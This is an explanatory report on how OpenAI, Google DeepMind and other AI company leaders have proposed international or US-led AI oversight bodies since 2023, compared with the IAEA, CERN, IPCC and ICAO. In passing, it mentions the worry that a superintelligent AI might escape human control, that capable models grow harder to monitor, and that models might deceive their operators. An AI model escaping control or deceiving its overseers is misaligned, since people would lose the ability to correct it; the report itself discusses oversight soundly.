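# What frontier AI company leaders have said about an international AI agency since 2023

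## What is an international AI agency, and what do the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do?

An international AI agency is a permanent body that several states set up and give some authority over artificial intelligence. Its powers could range from only publishing assessments to sending inspectors into data centres. No such AI inspectorate exists. The idea of an international agency reached a wide public in 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed borrowing from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the physics laboratory CERN as well. They were concerned about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time, and any stronger systems that might follow.

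An international body can do at least four separate jobs: assess the science for governments, carry out research that its members pay for jointly, set standards, or inspect and restrict. The IPCC does the first and CERN the second, and neither has the power to inspect or restrict anyone. The IAEA does carry out inspections. "An IPCC for AI" would therefore require states to give up almost nothing, while "an IAEA for AI", taken literally, would put foreign inspectors inside some of the world's most valuable companies.

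### Assessment, joint research and standards

The IPCC assesses research on climate change but does none of its own. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988. It now has 195 member governments, which fund it through voluntary contributions. Its unpaid authors read published research and judge how well the evidence supports each claim. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a study of possible AI bodies, reports that 234 scientists from 66 states worked on a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists, and any amendment must be consistent with the full scientific report. A government that has approved the text will find it awkward to dispute the science later, but it doesn't have to act on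 the findings.

CERN, founded in 1954, does joint research. It builds and runs particle accelerators near Geneva that no single member would have paid for. Its roughly two dozen member states, nearly all European, must contribute each year roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN does not limit the physics that members do at home and has no say over other laboratories. An AI body like CERN would produce research, or perhaps models, but would not restrict private companies unless another institution stepped in.

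The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. It has 193 member states, which pay assessed dues, and its council of 36 states adopts rules on matters such as pilot licensing and airworthiness. The rules are binding, but a state that cannot or will not follow one can opt out by notifying ICAO of the difference. ICAO also audits how well governments supervise their own airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Pressure to comply comes from other governments, which can keep out airlines from badly supervised countries. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could similarly refuse to import AI from countries that an international body had not certified.

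### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA has inspected and promoted nuclear energy since 1957. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. A board of 35 states runs the agency. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board names the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of any region those ten leave out. The full membership elects the rest. The leading nuclear states therefore always have seats, but none has a veto, since the board decides most matters by simple majority. Members share the cost on a scale based on the principles of the UN budget.

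"Safeguards" is the IAEA's term for the technical measures it uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The obligation to accept them comes mostly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection. The five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA inspects a selection of them. An AI inspectorate would mainly have to examine the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies but accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily.

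A state without nuclear weapons must first declare to the IAEA its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The state also submits facility designs and gives notice of transfers. Most of the information the IAEA uses comes from the state it is inspecting.

Inspectors then check the declaration, a process the IAEA's guide compares to a bank audit. They match the facility's records against the state's reports, then confirm that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of uranium or plutonium in it can reveal work the state did not declare. The IAEA does this with only about 275 inspectors, who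 together spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. In 2024 it carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites.

The inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's board. Each year the agency draws conclusions about the states with safeguards agreements in force. It leaves out some states with little or no nuclear activity because their outdated protocols limit what it can verify. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who must inform the board, and the board calls on the state to fix it. The penalties are mild for a government that wants a nuclear weapon. The board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, and the member states can suspend a persistent offender's rights.

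Anything stronger requires action by the UN Security Council, and the board must report non-compliance to it. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the history of safeguards.

Iran has gone through this sequence twice, with different results. The first time, the board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions, and they came back into force in 2025.

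The second finding came on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the referral came on 9 September 2026. Both dates are from The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters dispatch. (The Arms Control Association puts the finding in June 2026, perhaps confusing it with a later resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining uranium.) The referral took another vote and almost fifteen months, although the statute reads as though it followed directly from a finding. Twenty-three states voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which could not block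 the board, can block the Security Council.

### Why uranium is easier to count than software

The IAEA estimated that before the attacks of June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It is hard to imagine a comparable estimate for AI. Uranium is a physical material, so an auditor can notice when some is missing from a store. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and someone can copy it while leaving the original in place, so an inspector who audits the original will find nothing missing. Copying also leaves no dust for inspectors to swab, as they do for traces of uranium. An instrument can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but an inspector who has a model's file does not yet know what the model can do.

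McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, use this difference to argue against international agreements altogether. They argue that nuclear treaties can work because weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or too bulky to move unnoticed. Checking an AI agreement, they say, would require states to have deep access to one another's models, data and proprietary code, which nobody would grant with so much money and national security at stake. They want the United States to keep its lead and accept no binding limits, so they have little reason to look for a workable form of inspection. Still, their objection is serious for any rule about how a model behaves.

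This objection has less force against a limit on how much computing power a developer may use. Advanced chips are physical objects, few countries make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Ho and colleagues suggest that oversight of data centres could reveal large training runs, perhaps with automated monitoring that keeps state secrets from rival governments. But they cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model's performance four years later would take a hundredth of the computing power, and a compute threshold (a set amount of computing power above which special rules apply) would miss increasingly capable models unless somebody kept lowering it.

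The IAEA can count uranium only if its inspectors can reach it. Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium remain at one of those sites, but it cannot confirm how much has survived.

### Two American regulators: FINRA and the FAA

Two national bodies come up later in the debate as models for AI. One is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates brokers in the United States. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and their fees fund it. FINRA writes rules, examines the firms, and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals. The model is attractive for a fast-moving technology because the regulator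 can use industry money to hire expert staff without waiting for a vote in Congress. The worry is regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency that checks aircraft before they reach the market. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets federal safety rules before the FAA will certify it, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate to fly. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, so certification can depend on the manufacturer's honesty. This practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

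The FAA also assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. If an authority does not, the FAA can restrict its country's airlines' services to the United States. A national regulator can thus do some of an international agency's enforcement if its country's market is large enough.

### The four models of July 2023

Ho and colleagues published their study two months after OpenAI's call for an international authority. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. Another, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, was also an OpenAI contractor, and the rest came from universities and research institutes. As a research paper, the study commits neither company to anything, but it sets out the options in more detail than executives usually do in public. Ho and colleagues list eight functions an international body might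 perform and sort them into four possible institutions.

| Proposed institution | What it would do | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Too little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Standards lag behind the technology; states need a reason to join |
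| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi (vaccines), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous capabilities could spread; access alone may not help poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct large-scale technical safety research | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Companies may withhold their models; researchers would leave the companies |

The IAEA appears twice in the paper, once as an inspector and once as a supplier of fuel. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean a body that provides access to AI or one that polices it. The paper suggests combining the two, so that states that accept the rules would get the technology. Sam Altman's 2026 proposal for an American-led forum rests on a similar bargain. CERN appears only as a model for safety research, but "CERN for AI" could also mean a joint laboratory that builds the most powerful models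 itself, which would be a much larger undertaking.

The paper is cautious about inspection. It describes a range of monitoring options, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, through ICAO's checks on national regulators, to the detection and inspection of large data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it will be to get states to agree to it. A small membership of like-minded states can decide quickly, but may find it harder to bring in the others later, and the rules matter most for countries whose companies are at the frontier. The paper does not claim that its four institutions are the best arrangement.

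### Who speaks for the companies

The main speakers are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Hassabis for Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations as senior vice president. Hassabis is still involved in strategy for artificial general intelligence, but since the change he has not spoken as the laboratory's manager.

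Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks for the company, which he founded with other former OpenAI employees in 2021. Jack Clark, another co-founder, has also been prominent on policy. Microsoft, long OpenAI's largest investor, has argued its position on regulation mainly through its president, Brad Smith, and less often through its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, makes that company's decisions, but Nick Clegg, president of global affairs until early 2025, and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist until late 2025, made much of its public argument. Meta also had a particular stake in the question because it released its Llama models for anyone to download, and inspectors cannot recall files that thousands of people already have.

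### Five questions for any proposal

The leaders' stances can be compared on five questions. The first is what job the body would do. The second is whether its members would be every state, a group of allies, or just the few countries with frontier companies. The third is how binding its decisions would be: ICAO's standards bind a government unless it opts out by giving notice, while the IPCC's reports bind nobody. The fourth is what threshold of computing power or measured capability would trigger the rules, and who could change it. The fifth is who would enforce the rules. A national regulator could refuse a licence, or a group of states could cut off the supply of chips or models. If a proposal leaves enforcement to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any action.

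## What did OpenAI propose in 2023, and how has its proposal changed?

OpenAI first proposed an international agency in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short blog post published on 22 May 2023. Sam Altman wrote it with Greg Brockman (now the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (then its chief scientist). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

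In 2023, the three founders wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", and they described the post as their initial thinking. They did not ask governments to set up the agency at once, so Altman's later description of it as something for the future is consistent with the post.

### A threshold without a number

The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of a resource such as computing power. The founders gave no figure for either. Below the threshold, companies and open-source developers could work without licences or audits.

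Above that threshold, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, restrict deployment, and set security requirements. For example, it might let a developer offer a model to a few vetted customers but not to the public, or require the developer to protect the model's files from theft.

These powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which cannot forbid a state from opening a power station. An agency that decides how widely a company may release its product is more like the FAA, but the FAA has the authority of a national government. The founders did not say who would belong to their agency, how it would vote, or what it could do if a company or government refused to cooperate.

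OpenAI did suggest how the agency might find the projects under its authority, writing that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way". The electricity that large data centres use is as hard to hide as the buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) develops the same idea in more detail. Under its proposal, national regulators would require risk assessments and reports on data-centre use, and an international agency would harmonise and monitor their work. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips, a penalty that OpenAI's post does not include. Tracking can also show only that somebody is training a large model, not what the model can do.

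### A speed limit for AI

The founders also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. The developers could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability at the frontier, backed by a new organisation like the proposed agency. Alternatively, major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would become part of.

A threshold determines which projects the agency supervises, whereas a speed limit would slow all the leading projects, including those that pass every safety test. To enforce the limit, somebody would have to measure capability on a scale where "20 per cent more" has a clear meaning, and developers had not agreed on one in 2023.

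In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they used to create new models. It also called for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. By May, OpenAI's founders were instead proposing to limit the growth of capability, which was what they actually cared about. A compute limit would be easier to check, because an auditor can count chips and hours, but the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

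### Companies first, then countries

The founders wanted companies to start by voluntarily adopting some of the practices an agency might one day require. Individual countries could then impose them, and the international agency would come last. Nuclear safeguards developed in a different order, with the IAEA created before most of the obligations to accept its inspections. OpenAI's sequence lets companies and countries act without waiting for a treaty. But a company that moves first takes on burdens that its rivals avoid, and the founders did not explain how national rules would turn into an international authority.

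OpenAI wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. This would keep the agency out of arguments about censorship, on which the United States and China are unlikely to agree.

The founders considered the risks of existing AI comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have covered any product OpenAI sold in 2023. This exemption was convenient for OpenAI, but it would also have applied to smaller rivals and open-source developers, so the threshold did not obviously protect the company from competition. Regulatory capture is a greater worry with the safety standards, because the founders did not say who would write them.

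They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted they did not know how to arrange this. Altman had already told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was looking for a way to let much of the world elect representatives to a board governing AI, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*.

### Washington and Abu Dhabi

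On 16 May 2023, six days before the post, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Quartz reported that he asked for safety standards, audits and a new American agency that would license the development of large models and could revoke those licences.

Altman told the senators that the United States should lead and act first, but that rules would have to be global to work. He cited the IAEA as a precedent. He also thought that the concentrated supply of chips and America's power over the companies would help the United States set standards that other countries would join. American leadership was part of his thinking in 2023, although the post does not mention it.

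In Abu Dhabi on 6 June, during a world tour, Altman called AI an "existential risk" and again suggested that an agency like the IAEA should oversee it, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*. The United Arab Emirates was investing heavily in AI but had none of the leading companies. It might have had a seat in an international agency, whereas it would have had no say over an American regulator.

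### Did OpenAI fall silent?

OpenAI called for global oversight in 2023, and Altman still supported it in 2024. In May of that year, he said on the *All-In* podcast, a technology and investment show, that he would like an international agency to look at the most powerful systems and ensure reasonable safety testing. He thought systems capable of serious global harm were not many decades away, and he compared the oversight they would need to that of nuclear weapons.

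Altman was also nervous about overregulation. He said he would be happy with rules that covered only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. No company had a training computer that expensive at the time, so, as in 2023, the rules would not yet have applied to anyone. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought a law would be out of date within a year.

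The larger change came on 25 July 2024, when Altman published an article in the Washington Post. He presented AI as a contest between a democratic vision, which the United States and its allies would advance, and an authoritarian one. "There is no third option," he wrote, in a passage that Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes. He called for a global coalition of like-minded countries under American leadership, and for four steps:

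- stronger security, so that the coalition would keep its lead;
- many more data centres and power plants;
- clear rules on exports and foreign investment;
- new ways for the world to agree on norms for developing and deploying AI.

Altman discussed the international agency under the last of these. He recalled that he had spoken of something like the IAEA, but he now called it only one possible model. Another was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and that the US government helped to create in 1998. He also suggested linking the AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up, and adding an investment fund that countries could use to expand their computing capacity if they committed to democratic rules for AI.

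In 2023 Altman and his co-founders had not divided the world into camps. An inspectorate has to include rivals, because they are the most likely to distrust one another. If a coalition is trying to stay ahead of China, neither side has much reason to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. Altman did still want a continuing dialogue with China.

Some observers read the article as a request for government support. Scott Bade of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said that Altman wanted to position AI companies as national champions that deserved subsidies, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. The article's call for data centres and power plants supports this reading, but its inclusion of safety institutes and a fund for other countries is harder to explain this way.

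In 2025 Altman moved furthest from his original position. On 8 May he told the Senate's commerce committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. Two years earlier he had proposed licensing to another Senate panel. His 2025 testimony concerned American law, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what he then thought of an international agency. But an agency with the powers he had proposed in 2023 could also stop a company from releasing a model, and it is hard to see why he would let foreign governments share that power after opposing it for his own.

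In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman hoped that the world would soon begin discussing the broad limits within which people may use AI, but he proposed no body to set them. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI said that AI at about the current level should face minimal additional regulation, and certainly not fifty different sets of state rules. If superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, OpenAI expected to work with the governments of several countries, and with bodies such as their safety institutes, on dangers including bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

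OpenAI still wanted international cooperation in 2025, but in these two statements it relied on existing national bodies and did not ask for a new agency. Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need "something like an IAEA", Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

### The US-led forum

In a Financial Times article on 1 July 2026, Altman set out his most detailed plan for an international body since 2023. He had already raised the idea with heads of government at a G7 lunch in June. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Its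 members would include government representatives and independent technical experts.

In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, an Arabic translation of the article, Altman (2026) wrote that a country would become a member of the forum by complying with its rules. Companies in that country would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return get reliable access to advanced systems. Altman suggested starting with the G7 countries. He argued that without global safety standards, the only option left would be strict limits on AI, perhaps with each country acting alone.

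The United States had just provided an example of such limits. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both. OpenAI had agreed to offer its forthcoming GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government approved. A company that sells its models around the world has an interest in replacing sudden orders of this kind with stable rules, and so do its foreign customers.

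The offer of access gives countries a reason to join, which the 2023 post did not provide. The IAEA similarly combines inspection with technical help. The incentive should be strong for a country with no frontier models of its own, but it is much weaker for China, whose companies make advanced models and release many of them for anyone to download.

It would not discipline OpenAI either, because a lab does not need the forum's permission to use its own model. Altman wrote that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely, but the certification he described is a condition for receiving access. He did not explain what the forum would do if a lab ignored its standards and built a dangerous system. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens when a company trains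 a model. The obvious enforcer for OpenAI would be the US government, which would also lead the forum.

Altman gave three precedents: aviation safety, international financial rules and the IAEA. The first two suit the forum well because national regulators do most of the enforcement in both fields. The Basel Committee's rules on bank capital, for instance, have no legal force until governments adopt them. The IAEA suits the forum less well. Altman cited the agency's founding early in the Cold War as evidence that countries can cooperate when relations are bad, but its founding members included the Soviet Union, while the G7 consists of the United States and its allies.

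Altman also wrote that elected representatives must make the rules, and that a few companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions. In *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), the Portuguese business newspaper ECO saw a tension between his wish to spread AI's benefits democratically and the central role he gave Washington. In 2023 he and his co-founders had wanted people around the world to decide, but most of the people who would live with the forum's decisions do not vote in American elections.

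### What survived from 2023

| | May 2023 post | July 2024 article | July 2026 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Inspect and restrict the most powerful projects | Keep democracies ahead and agree on norms | Set standards, assess risks and provide access |
| Members | Not stated | Like-minded countries, with a dialogue with China | Countries that follow the rules, starting with the G7 |
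| Leader | Not stated | United States | United States |
| Threshold | Capability or compute, with no figure | None given | None given |
| Limit on capability growth | Possible yearly cap | None | None |
| Reason to join | Not stated | Investment fund for computing capacity | Reliable access to advanced AI |
| Role of the IAEA | Main model | One possible model | One of three precedents |

OpenAI kept the common safety standards, regular audits and IAEA comparison from its 2023 proposal. It also kept the idea of starting with national rules. Two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described American state and federal rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

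The 2026 article leaves out the 2023 plan's tracking of compute and energy, its limit on growth, and its explicit power to restrict deployment, although a forum that governs the laboratories might acquire that power. A newspaper article has little room for such details, so their absence does not prove that Altman had rejected them, but they would have constrained OpenAI more than any other part of the plan.

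### A limit without an enforcer

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman revived the idea of a limit on capability in a new form. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' intentions, might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

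The 2023 idea would have limited how quickly developers could make their systems more capable, but they could eventually have built a system of any ability. Under the 2026 idea, developers could advance as quickly as they liked up to a set level of ability, but would then have to stop until that level was raised.

Altman and Brockman also proposed a way to measure progress, which the 2023 post lacked. They favoured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model predicts a text of N words one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives them one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower scores are better.

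Perplexity has the advantage of being continuous, and it does not depend on exam questions that models may soon answer perfectly. OpenAI published its own scores over time, although it considered them commercially sensitive. But a score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into units, so laboratories would need a common test using text that none of their models had seen in training. Further training can also make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

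Another difficulty with a limit "relative to people" is that perplexity alone cannot show how far a model exceeds people in the abilities that matter for control. Even language models that nobody would call superintelligent have been better than people at guessing the next word for years.

Altman and Brockman wanted the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can still follow what a model is doing. They said models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. They did not specify what result would pass.

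The essay also does not say who would enforce the limits, and it mentions no agency, inspectors, government body or penalty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted the same day that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman accepted that interpreting the standards would require some judgement, but did not say whose. They left the final question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society". On X, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

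Hours earlier, Dario Amodei had asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Altman and Brockman did not ask for this. They wrote that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to human control, which leaves compliance to the companies for now.

This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the problem. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The inspectors they had proposed in 2023 could have found out. Altman had not abandoned international rules, since he had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards as recently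 as September. But he and Brockman did not say whether the US-led forum should adopt or enforce their new limits.

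## How has Demis Hassabis used the IPCC, CERN and IAEA comparisons?

In 2023 Demis Hassabis proposed three institutions, in sequence, as models for AI oversight, while OpenAI's founders relied mainly on one. He told the Guardian that October, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, that oversight should start with something like the IPCC and "build up from there". Eventually he wanted a counterpart of CERN to do international research on AI safety. Then there might "one day" be an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, according to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*, a summary of the interview. He cautioned that none of these comparisons applied directly to AI, though governments could learn from the existing bodies.

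Hassabis was much surer of an IPCC-style panel than of IAEA-style inspectors. He said the world had to start with the panel and that he would like to see a CERN-style laboratory, but he said only "maybe" about an inspectorate.

### Why the panel came before the inspectors

The order runs from the body that would require the least of governments to the one that would require the most. The laboratory falls in between because governments would have to fund it and probably persuade their companies to lend researchers and models.

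The order also makes technical sense, because in 2023 nobody could test whether a model would deceive its operators or help someone make a biological weapon as reliably as the IAEA can measure enriched uranium. Auditors sent into the companies then would have had little to check except paperwork. A panel could first establish which dangers experts agreed on, and a laboratory could then develop the tests auditors would need.

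The drawback of the IPCC model is that it is slow. Hassabis told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI. But the IPCC was part of that slow response. Governments founded it in 1988 and did not adopt binding emissions targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. On the same timetable, a panel founded in 2023 would have led to binding limits on AI in 2032. By 2026 Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, so the limits would probably have come too late.

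Hassabis's sequence also differed from the one OpenAI had published five months earlier, which left the international agency until last. All three of his proposed bodies were international, each with more power than the one before, so countries without a leading AI company would have had a role from the beginning.

### International standards, but no institution

In April 2025 Hassabis was still asking for cooperation, but in more general terms. He told TIME that the world needed international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). When asked what kept him up at night, he named the same standards, along with cooperation between countries, companies and researchers as AGI came close. He didn't mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA, or say who would write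 the standards or check compliance. TIME condensed the interview, so these omissions don't prove that he had dropped the idea of an agency.

Hassabis became more pessimistic about collective action. In 2023 he used climate change as a warning against delay. He later told Perrigo that he did not expect countries to act together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference to the climate, and that new technology, including AI, would have to solve the problem. If he is right, an IPCC for AI looks like a weak place to start, although he did not draw this conclusion.

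He also defended Google's decision to drop its pledge against military uses of DeepMind's AI, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. Sam Altman had used similar language in 2024 to argue for a US-led coalition. Hassabis did not call for such a coalition, and he still wanted standards that applied everywhere.

At the South by Southwest festival in London on 2 June 2025, Hassabis said he thought no rules would be meaningful without some form of international cooperation, because so many countries do AI research, build data centres or host AI systems. Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that he found agreement "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He had been just as pessimistic in February, when he told Axios (2025) during the Paris summit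 that rules work only if most nations agree to them. For the time being, he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change with the technology.

### CERN and the IAEA return

Hassabis used the CERN comparison again in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in the development of bigger models if every other major AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied. He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. He imagined an international CERN where the best researchers would take the final steps together, while philosophers, social scientists and economists helped work out what people wanted from the technology. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange.

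The CERN-style laboratory Hassabis described in 2026 would have a far bigger role than the one he described to the Guardian in 2023, which would have studied safety while companies went on building the models. The later version would do the last and most valuable part of the building itself, so Google and its rivals would have to give up the work they were competing to finish first. Hassabis did not say how they might be persuaded to do so.

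Hassabis did not expect it to happen soon either. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment", and that a pause by one company, one nation "or even the West" would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright, the journalist whose newsletter the post reproduces, thought the promise of a pause was easy to make because nobody expected all the competitors to join one. He is right, but Hassabis's condition of global agreement matters more for what followed, because his next detailed plan would start with one nation.

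By April 2026 he had also returned to the IAEA comparison. When the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked what he would do for AI safety if he had a magic wand, he asked for "some kind of international body, maybe similar to the atomic agency", according to a transcript on Versolexis. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would feed into it. Britain and the United States already had them, and Hassabis suggested that other countries with strong research set up their own. Researchers would help choose the tests, and a model that passed might receive a certificate, which he compared to the Kitemark, a British quality mark for products.

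In 2023 he had said only that the agency would audit AI systems. His idea was now that national institutes would do the auditing, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization relies on national regulators to supervise airlines. The IAEA, by contrast, employs its own inspectors. A government could accept national audits more easily, since its own officials would examine its companies' models. But other governments would have to trust those officials' reports, and China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's.

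The magic wand question set feasibility aside, so Hassabis's answer shows what he wanted but little about what he expected. Elsewhere in the interview he called the international system very fragmented and the timing "sort of crazy". Fortune (2026) reported in the same month that he thought getting AGI "safely over the line" would be very hard given present geopolitics.

### The standards body of July 2026

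On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it, he first asked the United States to create a Standards Body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials. He wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

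In *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, Hassabis said he had decided to publish his essay after the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. He also said the government's sudden restrictions on Mythos had shown him that Washington needed a settled procedure. The body his essay proposes is American, with no seats for other countries, although both headlines call it global.

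The body would first decide which models to examine by choosing a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do, and setting threshold scores. A model that reached them would be "Frontier-class", and its developer a "Frontier Lab". All other models would be exempt, including those of most start-ups and universities. Unlike a compute threshold, this test would not go out of date as training becomes cheaper. Hassabis gave no figures for the threshold, and neither did OpenAI in 2023.

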